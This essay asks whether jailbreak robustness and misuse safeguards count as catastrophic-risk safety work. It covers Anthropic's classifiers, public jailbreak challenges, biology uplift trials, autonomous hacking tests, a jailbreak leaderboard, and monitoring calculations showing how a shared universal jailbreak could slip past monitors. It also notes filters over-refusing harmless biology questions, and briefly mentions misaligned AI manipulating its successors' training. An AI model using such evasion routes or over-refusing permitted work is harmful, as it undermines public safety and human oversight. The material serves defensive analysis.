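# Does jailbreak robustness and misuse safeguarding count as catastrophic-risk safety work?

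## What misuse safeguards are, and what it means for them to "count"

Misuse safeguards are the measures an AI company takes to stop people from using its models to do harm. The company trains the model to refuse some requests, filters what users type and what the model writes back, checks who holds an account, monitors traffic and bans offenders. Jailbreak robustness is how well these measures work against a user who tries to get around them. Safety researchers at companies including Anthropic and Google DeepMind spend part of their time on this work. They usually justify it by the risk of catastrophe, such as a biological weapon or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

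People who worry about AI catastrophes disagree about how much misuse safeguards are worth, though a fair part of the disagreement is over terminology. Some consider the safeguards straightforward catastrophe prevention. Others see them as closer to content moderation, which filters material that is offensive, illegal or embarrassing to the company but not catastrophic. Still others think the effort should go toward the risk from AI systems that might pursue their own goals.

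### Misuse, misalignment and jailbreaks

Misuse is a person deliberately using an AI system to cause harm, while misalignment is an AI system pursuing aims that its developers and users did not intend. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI, distinguishes them by the adversary, which is the user in misuse and the AI in misalignment. Its example of misuse is a hacker who gets an AI system to help attack critical infrastructure. Its example of misalignment is a system that gives confident answers that survive human checking, although, in the paper's terms, the system knows they are wrong.

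Fixing misalignment does not necessarily prevent misuse. A model that faithfully does what its user wants is more useful to someone who wants to poison a city. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) treats both as catastrophic risks and argues that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. One forbidden answer does little to help someone with a long laboratory process ahead, so the companies worry most about universal jailbreaks, single methods that defeat the safeguards on nearly all questions in a dangerous field. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) write in *Constitutional Classifiers* that such a method in effect turns the model into a version without safeguards. Their paper describes Anthropic's main defense, which relies on classifiers,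 which are separate models that read inputs or outputs and flag or block the dangerous ones.

Uplift is how much an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with other available help. A model that recites a passage from a library textbook gives almost no uplift, even if the transcript looks alarming. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an uplift study as one that compares people who have the AI system with a baseline, such as people who have only the internet. Sharma and colleagues think that a model must meet three conditions to give a non-expert significant uplift. It must be reliable, because a novice cannot check the science, it must help with the vast majority of the questions that come up along the way, and its answers must be detailed and specific. Anthropic built its defense around universal jailbreaks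 because they provide all three at once.

Which safeguards apply depends on how a person accesses the model. Misuse via API means misuse of a model that runs on the developer's servers and that customers reach through an interface (the API). The developer can monitor and filter this traffic and close the account. Misuse via weights means misuse of a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds. Anyone with a copy, whether published by the developer or stolen, can run the model without a classifier and remove its refusals.

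Security can make weights harder to steal. Anthropic, for instance, limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. Because the files are so large, this limit gives the company time to notice a theft. Once a developer has published the weights, filters on its servers can't restrain people who run their own copies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, includes the judgment that large numbers of people are more likely to get an unguarded model through a universal jailbreak than through theft. That judgment concerns a company that keeps its weights private, so it doesn't apply to models that anyone can download.

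### Aim, effect and priority

Someone who asks whether misuse safeguarding "counts" as catastrophic-risk work may be asking whether it targets catastrophes rather than embarrassment or petty crime (aim), whether it makes a catastrophe less likely (effect), or whether the next safety researcher would do more good here than elsewhere (priority).

A measure can count in one sense but not in another. A fallout shelter program is aimed at catastrophe even if the shelters leak. A measure can also have a large total effect while the next person to join adds hardly anything. Suppose, with invented numbers, that forty people build filters that cut the yearly chance of an AI-assisted pandemic from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. A forty-first person might barely reduce that risk further, but might reduce a different risk by more if they joined a team of three studying deceptive models. The filters would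 then count by both aim and effect, but hiring the forty-first person to work on them would still be a mistake.

Most of the disagreement is about priority. For example, critics often say that companies would build these filters anyway, for commercial and legal reasons. They accept that the filters are useful but deny that a safety-minded researcher adds much by working on them. People also disagree about effect, meaning how much models help with misuse and whether filters stop determined people. But two researchers could agree on these questions and still assign the next hire to different teams, because that choice also depends on how likely misalignment is to end badly and whether anyone knows what to do about it.

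Aim ought to be the easy one. The content-moderation charge is the main reason it is not.

### Where the content-moderation charge comes from

In 2022, as image and text generators were reaching a wide public, much of what people encountered as AI safety was a refusal to do something that seemed harmless. For a time, OpenAI did not let people use its image generator DALL-E to make or edit photorealistic faces. Some users blamed such limits on prudishness, politics or fear of lawsuits, and concluded that this was what "AI safety" meant.

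In a 2022 post titled *AI alignment is distinct from its near-term applications*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described alignment as the technical problem of building AI systems that try to do what their designer wants. Whether a chatbot writes erotica or gives opinions on current politics is a separate decision, and a solution to the technical problem would let each developer decide it either way.

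Christiano worried that companies would use alignment methods to train extremely cautious products, and that people would then hold these up as the field's key successes. Frustrated customers might think that alignment just meant "making AI systems inoffensive". This confusion could undermine efforts to stop AI from killing everyone, which was why he cared about alignment.

Under Christiano's definition, refusing to help make a nerve agent is a decision about what the product should do, much like refusing to write erotica, so the filter that enforces the refusal is not in itself alignment research. This is not an argument against weapons filters, since they may still prevent a catastrophe.

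Stephen Casper, another AI safety researcher, soon answered with what he called "a reply but not an objection". He accepted the worry about backlash but disputed that existential safety, meaning work to prevent human extinction or something comparably final, is separate from work on near-term problems, which he said included cybersecurity and the misuse of text and image generators. He argued that harms short of extinction matter in themselves, and that people who work on them are natural allies whom the existential-safety community had needlessly put off. He thought the community's dismissiveness caused much more backlash than timid chatbots did. A commenter under the post argued that existential-safety researchers would do better to keep their distance from near-term advocates, because the engineers who build AI regard many of those advocates as scolds.

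Casper's remaining reason bears most directly on misuse work. He found it very hard to imagine society handling near-term AI well without developing tools and rules that people could later adapt for higher stakes. Safe self-driving cars would require better methods for robustness and anomaly detection. Handling misuse of media generators would require laws that define harm and provide recourse, and those laws might later restrict riskier systems. This is a claim about transfer, the degree to which methods, staff skills or rules built against misuse also reduce misalignment risk. His argument rests on plausibility, and he did not point to a tool that had already transferred. If he is right, even a filter aimed at lesser harms could be valuable to people who care only about extinction.

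### What the strictest safeguards cover

Filters for offensive text and filters for help with weapons use the same methods, so knowing what a filter is for requires looking at its rules. Sharma and colleagues write a list of rules in ordinary language and train their classifiers on examples that a model generates from it. Their rules for chemical weapons allow explanations of high-school chemistry but not help with acquiring, purifying or scaling up the production of restricted chemicals. If a list of slurs replaced those rules, much the same procedure would produce a profanity filter. Sharma and colleagues note that developers could also update the rules to address threats from misaligned models.

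Anthropic has published the scope of its misuse safeguards in some detail. Its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) deployment standard is a stricter set of safeguards that the company first activated in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. These measures cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They do not cover large cyberattacks, the other common example of catastrophic misuse.

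Within CBRN, Anthropic narrowed its safeguards further, to blocking help with extended, end-to-end weapons work that goes beyond what people can already do without a language model. The company said the measures do not aim to stop jailbreaks that are not universal, or to withhold single pieces of commonly available information, such as the chemical formula for the nerve agent sarin. The filters may still block that formula incidentally.

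Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the longer report on the same measures, explains the reasoning. Biosecurity experts had advised the company that models could add to the danger mostly by helping with long processes that need repeated exchanges. The company worries less about jailbreaks that damage the model's abilities so badly that the result is unlikely to help an attacker. At launch, the real-time classifiers covered only biological weapons, a narrower scope than the standard itself. Vetted organizations can get exemptions from some of the blocking so that legitimate scientists can keep working.

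Anthropic put its new effort into long technical workflows that few ordinary users would ever attempt. It left requests for the sarin formula, and the one-off tricks that users post online, to its older and weaker baseline, which includes training the model to refuse dangerous CBRN requests. This would be an odd design for content moderation. A company that mainly feared embarrassing screenshots would focus on those cases, because a picture of a chatbot reciting the sarin formula would spread easily.

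So the charge fails against ASL-3, at least as a claim about its aim. It is stronger against some jailbreak studies. A study whose test questions concern insults or pirated films has a much weaker claim to be catastrophe prevention than one whose questions concern nerve agents, even if the technique is identical. Aiming at a catastrophic threat also doesn't show that the threat was real at the time. Anthropic had not determined that Claude Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need the ASL-3 safeguards when it activated them, and it described the step as a precaution.

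Anthropic has since kept misuse and misalignment apart in its written policy. The version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 ties the ASL-3 protections to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and deploy chemical or biological weapons. A separate entry covers misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, such as an AI system with wide access inside an AI company that might manipulate how the company trains the system's successors. The remedies for that risk include code review and monitoring of the company's internal use of AI.

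### What counts as catastrophic in California law

SB 53, which California enacted on September 29, 2025, requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk". The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a model, or its use or release of one, will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. A California State Assembly committee analysis gives the same thresholds.

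The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon; carried out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it; or evaded the control of its developer or user. The definition therefore covers both weapons assistance and loss of control, and the legislature's findings refer to "malicious uses and malfunctions" together.

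The statute leaves out risks from information that people can already get in substantially similar form from a source other than this kind of AI model. This exclusion reflects the idea of uplift and is consistent with Anthropic's decision not to build its strictest defenses around the sarin formula. The definition does not cover all misuse. A cyberattack qualifies only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so a hacker who closely steers a model through an attack seems to fall outside that part of the definition, whatever the damage.

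Under California law, the risk that a model will help someone build a biological weapon is a catastrophic risk if the likely harm is large enough. That clearly answers the question of aim, but it doesn't help with priority, because the definition doesn't rank the risks that meet its threshold. An incident that seriously injures 51 people can qualify, and so can the end of civilization. The statute doesn't specify how a developer should divide its safety staff among such risks. It also addresses risks that a developer's own conduct creates, whereas a researcher choosing between two teams needs to know what would happen on each if someone else took the job, or nobody did.

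Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in two senses. In a policy framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) recommended that governments adopt a definition in line with SB 53, and it listed biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research and development as the risks to cover. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic uses the term for the most severe harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and expressly does not adopt any statutory definition. A researcher who uses this stricter definition can agree that an attack that kills 60 people is a catastrophe under California law and still doubt that preventing it is the best use of the few people who work on AI safety.

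## The case that blocking misuse prevents catastrophes

People who make this case use an engineered pandemic as their main example. Aidan O'Gara, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that AI models will become able to give people with little training expert help with mass-casualty weapons. People who want that help will go to the most capable models, which companies run on their own servers, and a model with weak safeguards will give it to them. On this argument, safeguards that work close off a route to catastrophe.

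In 2023, O'Gara thought that models lacked key information about bioweapons, and he wasn't sure they were more useful than a textbook. He relied on a forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had told Congress that he expected this to change within two or three years. But the safeguards were already clearly weak. One automated method got GPT-4 to misbehave in 46.9% of attempts, and undergraduates in a class at MIT had got past ChatGPT's refusals on bioweapons.

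O'Gara did not expect the problem to be solved quickly. Over a decade, researchers had published thousands of papers on adversarial robustness, the ability of an AI system to withstand inputs designed to make it fail. Nicholas Carlini, a leading researcher in the field, estimated that 90% of the published defenses were roughly useless. O'Gara also estimated that hiring people to read every message would cost between a third and nearly all of a $20 monthly ChatGPT subscription, depending on wages. Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, replied that bans and human review of the most suspicious messages would probably be enough, even if models were no more robust than in 2023. O'Gara thought that even an imperfect defense was worth having, because most would-be attackers can't devise a new jailbreak themselves.

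He wanted robustness research to "count" as useful safety research, but he did not argue that any particular person should choose this work. He thought it should make up no more than 5 or 10% of what safety-focused researchers produce. He was thinking of a future field of 10,000 people, which would need more research directions than the few that were then popular. His claim was mainly about the effect of the research.

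### The attacker Anthropic has in mind

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) later described the attacker in more detail, as someone with a basic scientific education who would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Anthropic worries most that such people will copy a highly effective universal jailbreak that someone else has published. It thinks they are unlikely to devise one themselves, exploit an account with an exemption or steal the model's weights.

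Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives two reasons for focusing on biology. A virus could spread far beyond the initial target, and laboratory materials and equipment have become cheaper and easier to get. Lack of know-how is therefore a larger part of the remaining obstacles for an attacker, and a model can supply that know-how.

Anthropic acknowledges a weak point in this account. A person might get a good plan in one short session and carry it out over months without the model, so a jailbreak that isn't universal could still do great damage. Anthropic thinks sustained advice is far more likely to help, but it isn't confident about this, and its protection against brief help is weaker.

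### How much models help with biology

AI models do well on written tests of virology. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about why a laboratory experiment has gone wrong, often with a photograph, and is meant to capture practical knowledge that is hard to find in textbooks. Richard Moulange, who works on AI and biosecurity at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in January 2026 that expert virologists scored about 22% on questions in their own specialties. Teams of experts scored about 40%, he said, and the best model of early 2025 about 45%.

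Uplift studies measure how much AI models help people do a task, which a model's test score does not. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 biology novices hard problems to solve at a computer, some of which took up to 13 hours. With AI models, novices were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone. Despite the models' ordinary safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information with possible dangerous uses. Anthropic found a similar advantage when it gave people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. Biodefense experts gave much higher marks to plans from people who could use a Claude 4 model without safeguards than to plans from people who had only the internet.

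Most of this advantage disappeared in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks to teach themselves tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. A random half could use leading models from mid-2025, without safety classifiers, and the rest had the internet but no AI. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

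This is good evidence that the models of 2025 did not turn novices into virologists. It is weaker evidence that they made no difference, because only nine people finished. The 95% confidence interval for the AI group's relative success runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to about 2.6 times that rate. The AI group did better on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though their data were also compatible with no benefit.

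Poor manual skill was only part of the problem, because the models also often recommended the wrong materials on one core task. Newer models may well make fewer such mistakes. The trial ended in August 2025, so the models it tested are now well over a year old.

Moulange expects AI to give the largest boost to people with some expertise, such as a trained biologist who lacks some of the necessary skills. He thinks novices are the wrong people to worry about because a complete beginner will probably fail even with good advice, and the most capable groups can already manage without it. He points to Anthropic's trials with PhD-level biologists, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave little uplift, Claude Opus 4 gave a meaningful amount, and Claude Opus 4.5 brought participants close to a critical threshold that the company had set in advance. He puts the chance of an AI-enabled viral pandemic in 2026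 at 1 to 2%.

If Moulange is right, the danger is more serious than the trial with novices suggests, but Anthropic's safeguards are less suited to it. A trained biologist needs fewer answers, so brief help might be enough, and their questions would look more like ordinary research.

### What models can do as hackers

The evidence of dangerous ability is much stronger for hacking. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes how two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network without human help. AISI staff spent five months building and securing the network, called Zero Energy, and did not plant a way in for the models to find. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, as Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five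 hours* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

Models' cyber capabilities are advancing quickly. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier AISI test, which used a small, weakly defended network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI says the December results support OpenAI's own rating of both Astra models as "Critical" for cyber capability.

The conditions favored the attacker, as Zorz explained in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had turned off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection, but no security team was monitoring it or responding to the break-in. It was small, with no cloud services or real users, and a setup mistake gave the models more access than AISI had intended. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. The result doesn't show that either model could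 break into a bank with an alert security team, let alone cause a catastrophe.

Even so, the gap between what the model can do and what it enables a novice to do is much smaller in hacking than in biology. Someone with a virology protocol still has to do the laboratory work, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra did the hacking itself after AISI gave it a goal, at a median cost of $168 per run. A customer who could get past the model's safeguards would need very little skill to use it the same way.

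### Whether the filters hold

To train its Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic has Claude use a list of rules to write sample questions and answers, some allowed and some forbidden. The developers vary these samples by translating them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They then train one classifier to check what users send and another to check what the model writes. They also include harmless questions from a contractor in the training data so that the classifiers don't learn to block everything that sounds scientific. If a new kind of attack appears, the developers can revise the rules and retrain the classifiers.

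Sharma and colleagues first asked 183 people to try to break a prototype. Over two months, the participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak, for a reward of up to $15,000. None succeeded, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used a lot of computing power. The researchers then built a more practical version, different from the one the participants had faced, and tested it on 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak attempts. It cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of harmless requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and the system used 23.7% more computing power.

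In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a model with safeguards, using eight questions about chemical weapons. The safeguards held for five days. Over the next two days, four entrants got answers to all eight questions, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. Each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50. Their answers usually contained less detail than a model without safeguards would have given.

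The demonstration was easier than a real attack in some ways. An automatic grader told participants when an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to test the instructions in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. However, the classifiers it deployed in May 2025 were smaller and designed to wrongly block fewer requests, and the company warned that they might be less robust than the demonstration's.

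In January 2026 Anthropic described a design that requires much less computation. A simple probe monitors the model's internal activity during every exchange and passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier, which evaluates the question and answer together. The system adds about 1% to the computation required. In 1,700 hours of testing and 198,000 attempts, testers found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak.

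Most novices would fail if finding a jailbreak took fifty hours of skilled work, but one expert could find a method and publish it for everyone else. Anthropic therefore pays people who report universal jailbreaks and hires firms to watch forums and black markets for them. It says it can often adjust the classifiers within one to ten days. If building a weapon takes weeks or months of steady advice, a published jailbreak would probably stop working before a novice had finished. A secret jailbreak could last much longer, since Anthropic would have to spot it in its own traffic.

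The published figures for hacking are less reassuring. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model still fails to refuse about one request in twelve, so preventing misuse depends heavily on OpenAI's monitoring and its stricter limits for higher-risk accounts.

### Attackers can choose another model

If one company turns someone away, they can try another. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compared flagship models from four companies in July 2026 for FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization. The researchers tried 1,000 random combinations of widely accessible jailbreak methods and 500 expert-guided combinations on questions about CBRN weapons, explosives and hacking. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked more than 75% of the time in at least one of these fields,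 a looser standard than Anthropic's.

| Model (company) | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | None found |

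The zeros don't prove that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were secure, because Timm and colleagues left out more powerful methods that adapt to the model under attack. The totals also don't show differences between fields. The expert-guided combinations included no universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5, although the same kind of search had found ten on its predecessor, Grok 4.3.

These results show a limit to what any one company can achieve. If a poorly guarded model is as capable as Claude, Anthropic's filters will mostly send attackers to that model. The filters prevent more harm when Claude is well ahead of every model that would comply with attackers' requests, and even a lead of a few months can matter a great deal. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship in the July comparison, never broke into Zero Energy, but by November OpenAI had two models that broke in on every completed run. Strong safeguards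 on the most capable model can keep a new ability away from attackers until a less guarded competitor, or a model with published weights, catches up.

Timm and colleagues also point out that the weaker companies could fix these failures with publicly described defenses that their competitors already use. The immediate need at xAI and Google was therefore to adopt known methods. This supports the case for safeguards, but it is weaker evidence that the field needs more researchers to invent them.

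### The cost to biologists

Filters also block people who mean no harm. In June 2026, soon after a US export-control order led to Claude Fable 5's suspension, an anonymous biologist published a guest post titled *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*. Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI developers, sponsored the post. The biologist complained that Fable 5's safeguards, as released, blocked questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework. The biologist added that the model might plausibly refuse everything asked by someone with a history of interest in biology.

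The biologist also objected that outsiders can't inspect the tests behind Anthropic's warnings about biological risk. Anthropic had released a different biology benchmark, and the biologist reported finding several errors in it within an hour. One question asked which human organ a dataset came from, but the genes belonged to a mouse. This gives outsiders a reason to want a trusted third party to check the secret tests, though it doesn't show that those tests are just as flawed.

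Anthropic's main answer is to exempt vetted users. Before its staff lift the real-time classifiers for a customer, they check the customer's organization, compliance with company policies and information security. The company has also tried to refuse fewer harmless requests. During a month on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the January 2026 system refused 0.05% of them.

That average doesn't settle the complaint, because it comes from a different model and because an overall rate can be low even if biologists are refused often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one harmless request in 200 concerns biology and that the filter wrongly blocks a tenth of those. The overall rate would still be 0.05%, but biologists would have one in ten of their biology questions refused. A separate rate for biology questions would be much more informative.

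Exemptions work best for established laboratories. They do little for students or patients, who have no organization to vouch for them. They may also give access to some of the skilled people Moulange worries about. His example of a highly capable individual was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax expert at a leading US biodefense laboratory who allegedly carried out the anthrax attacks of 2001. A company that checked Ivins's employer would have had little reason to turn him away.

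Moulange still favors trusted access. He would give new models to biodefense researchers, including those who develop vaccines and watch for outbreaks, before the public gets them, possibly with government security clearances as a check. Wrongly blocking these researchers' questions can add to the risk of a pandemic, so a filter that stops too much biology partly defeats its purpose.

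## The case that the effort would do more good on misalignment

Ryan Greenblatt, now chief scientist at the safety organization Redwood Research, thinks AI companies should guard against catastrophic misuse. But in 2023 he doubted that misuse via API was the best problem for most altruistic researchers to work on. He said he would remain somewhat skeptical even if the safeguards proved hard to build.

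Greenblatt considered four ways people could do serious harm through a company's servers: cybercrime, mass persuasion, bioterrorism and unauthorized research to make AI more capable. The first two would probably take a huge number of queries. He expected society to notice them long before the damage was comparable to ten million deaths, and he thought heavy restrictions on access would then be politically feasible. A company could detect large-scale unauthorized AI research by checking random samples of its traffic.

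He was less sure about bioterrorism. He doubted that AI help would greatly increase the chance of an attack that killed more than 100 million people, because attackers would still need physical trial and error and few competent people want to kill on that scale. He added that many people who knew more about the subject were more worried, partly for reasons they considered too dangerous to publish. O'Gara replied that if catastrophes are hard to cause, they would also be hard for AI systems with their own goals to cause. Greenblatt agreed, but thought this reduced the danger from such systems less than O'Gara supposed.

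Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices on the blog AI Lab Watch, later ranked the problems similarly. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025), he called misalignment and theft of model weights much larger problems than misuse via API. He thinks misuse is a fairly small part of the total risk and that developers largely know how to prevent it on their own servers. Companies also only need to deny attackers help they couldn't get from published, stolen or poorly guarded models. He expects everyone to see that misuse is serious before it becomes catastrophic, and companies could then stop offering their models widely.

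That last reason, early warning, is weakest for biology. Hackers would probably do a lot of visible damage before causing a catastrophe, but an engineered pandemic might come without warning. Greenblatt relied on early warning only for cybercrime, persuasion and, less confidently, AI research. Neither argument includes an estimate of how likely each kind of catastrophe is, so the ranking depends heavily on judgment.

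### Catching one query in twenty

Greenblatt argues that misuse via API is manageable, on the assumption that a bioweapon project would need hundreds of queries or more. He proposed removing biology data from the main model's training and offering a separate, closely watched biology model. Several automated monitors would score each query, and people would read the most suspicious 0.1%.

For his calculation he assumed a project of 100 queries and a weak monitoring system that catches a skilled attacker's dangerous query only 5% of the time. The attacker gets one query through with probability 0.95 and all 100 with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. The chance that the company catches the attacker before the project is finished is therefore

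1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%.

How often monitors catch a misuser depends heavily on how many queries that person needs. Greenblatt acknowledged that a few very good answers, between 1 and 30, might be enough, though he doubted it. The same monitors would catch someone who needed 30 answers about 79% of the time, but someone who needed 10 only 40% of the time. The lower detection rate would be a serious problem if the main danger comes from trained biologists, who need less help.

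The risk also depends on how many people try. With 200 attackers, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70%. Greenblatt proposed that the company commit in advance to shutting down its biology service, or making its monitoring much more reliable, if the FBI had more than three open investigations into attempts to build bioweapons with the company's models. If attackers came one at a time, the chance that one would succeed before the company caught four would be only about 2%.

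Both results assume that each query has an independent chance of being caught. That assumption would fail for a universal jailbreak, because a method that hides one query from the monitors will probably hide the next one too. The chance of catching its user might therefore be closer to 5% than to 99.4%. The shutdown rule wouldn't help much, because it takes effect only after the company has caught people. If 200 attackers shared the method, the company might see no sign of the attacks.

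Greenblatt's main protection against this was to stop attackers from practicing. They would have to fool the model and all the monitors, and they would learn that they had failed only when the company banned them. He proposed testing the system with a team of biology and AI experts who knew its general design and could rehearse on other models. The system would fail if the team could get about 50 varied bioweapons queries through without a very high chance of detection.

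O'Gara objected that automated monitors save money only if they resist attack. He estimated that monitoring a service as large as Google Search would cost about $30 billion a year if people had to read everything, or roughly two-thirds of the search business's estimated profit. Under Greenblatt's plan, people would read far less. Even on O'Gara's highest estimate for ChatGPT, reading one query in a thousand would cost about two cents per subscriber each month. O'Gara conceded that the models of 2023 could probably meet Greenblatt's 5% requirement, but he worried that new attacks, especially ones hidden in images, would make monitoring harder.

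For hacking, Greenblatt thought a company could tolerate many more failures. He suggested that a company might keep the damage below $100 million just by holding criminal queries below 100,000, because a model that wasn't vastly superhuman would mostly make hackers' labor cheaper. That reasoning looks weaker now that GPT-6.2 Astra can break into a hardened test network by itself. A commenter had warned him that a few queries to a superhuman model could be dangerous, and that such a model would attract governments and other well-funded attackers. Greenblatt agreed, but thought this might happen only after AI had transformed the world.

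### Copies that filters can't reach

These calculations don't apply to misuse by people who have a model's weights. A commenter who tested models for biological risk told Greenblatt that open models were the hard part of the problem, since anyone could cheaply train dangerous knowledge back into them. The commenter had done this with a version of Meta's Llama and found the results alarming, but had no objective measure of the danger. Greenblatt doubted that such models made a bioweapon more than four times easier to build. He added a note to his post saying that his plan did nothing about open models and that he hoped developers would not release dangerous ones.

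Theft of the weights is the other route. Stein-Perlman uses a scale of security levels on which SL3 should keep weights from criminal groups and SL5 from governments. In August 2025 he thought SL3 was appropriate for the models of the time. He believed Google DeepMind's statement that it had reached SL2, but considered that level inadequate. He found xAI's claim to be secure against motivated non-state attackers "very implausible". He thought Anthropic's security would be adequate if it was as good as the company said, but its standard did not require protection against many insiders, whose accounts outsiders might hack. He thought no company was on track to keep out governments by the time AI dramatically sped up AI research.

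If model weights are easy to steal, API filters are less valuable, but misuse is still as large a problem. That is a reason to move effort from filters to securing the weights, and Greenblatt exempted theft prevention from his skepticism. Someone persuaded by this part of the argument might leave a classifier team to protect weights rather than to work on misalignment.

### A recruiting post and an objection

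In 2025, Dave Orr, who leads Anthropic's Safeguards team, published *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic* to recruit machine-learning experts to build the classifiers and probes that monitor Claude. A commenter replied that most people who could do this job could do something better, such as reducing the risk from misalignment.

The commenter gave much the same reasons as Stein-Perlman and estimated that open models lag the best ones by 6 to 12 months. They also argued that most of the risk from misuse via API came from companies other than Anthropic. Better filters on Claude probably wouldn't spread to those companies, whereas alignment research at Anthropic might well make several companies' models safer.

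Orr fully endorsed alignment work but disagreed that safeguards stay within the company that builds them. He thought good safeguards at Anthropic could push competitors to improve, and said Anthropic's work had influenced him when he was at Google DeepMind. When asked whether Anthropic would keep publishing its safeguards research, he said it planned to. Another commenter thought the main reason to take the safeguards job was that its methods and politics might transfer to work on misalignment, but advised people worried about misalignment to prefer Anthropic's alignment science team by default.

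Orr's experience is direct evidence of influence, though it comes from one person who was recruiting for a team. According to Stein-Perlman, Google DeepMind was also using classifiers by August 2025, but had published almost nothing about how well they worked. Google's flagship model still had universal jailbreaks in FAR.AI's July 2026 comparison. Good practice seems to spread between companies, but slowly and incompletely.

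### Whether companies would do it anyway

Greenblatt called serious misuse a huge threat to AI companies' commercial success, which gives them a reason to build safeguards without help from safety-minded researchers. But he thought it was unclear whether they would adopt his measures by default. The strongest evidence that they would comes from the release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

Anthropic found more people to work on misuse safeguards when a major product, Fable 5, depended on them. Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes how extra safeguards made it possible to sell Fable 5 to everyone by sending risky requests to a weaker model. In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards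 by transferring staff from other teams.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of the government's intervention. Amazon researchers had found a way to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding.

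Anthropic had other reasons to satisfy the government. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, pointed to the company's federal contracts and plans to go public, which open hostility from the administration could have endangered. The episode also supports Greenblatt's prediction that restricting access would be politically feasible, because the government acted against a leading model before any catastrophe, over a jailbreak that researchers had reported.

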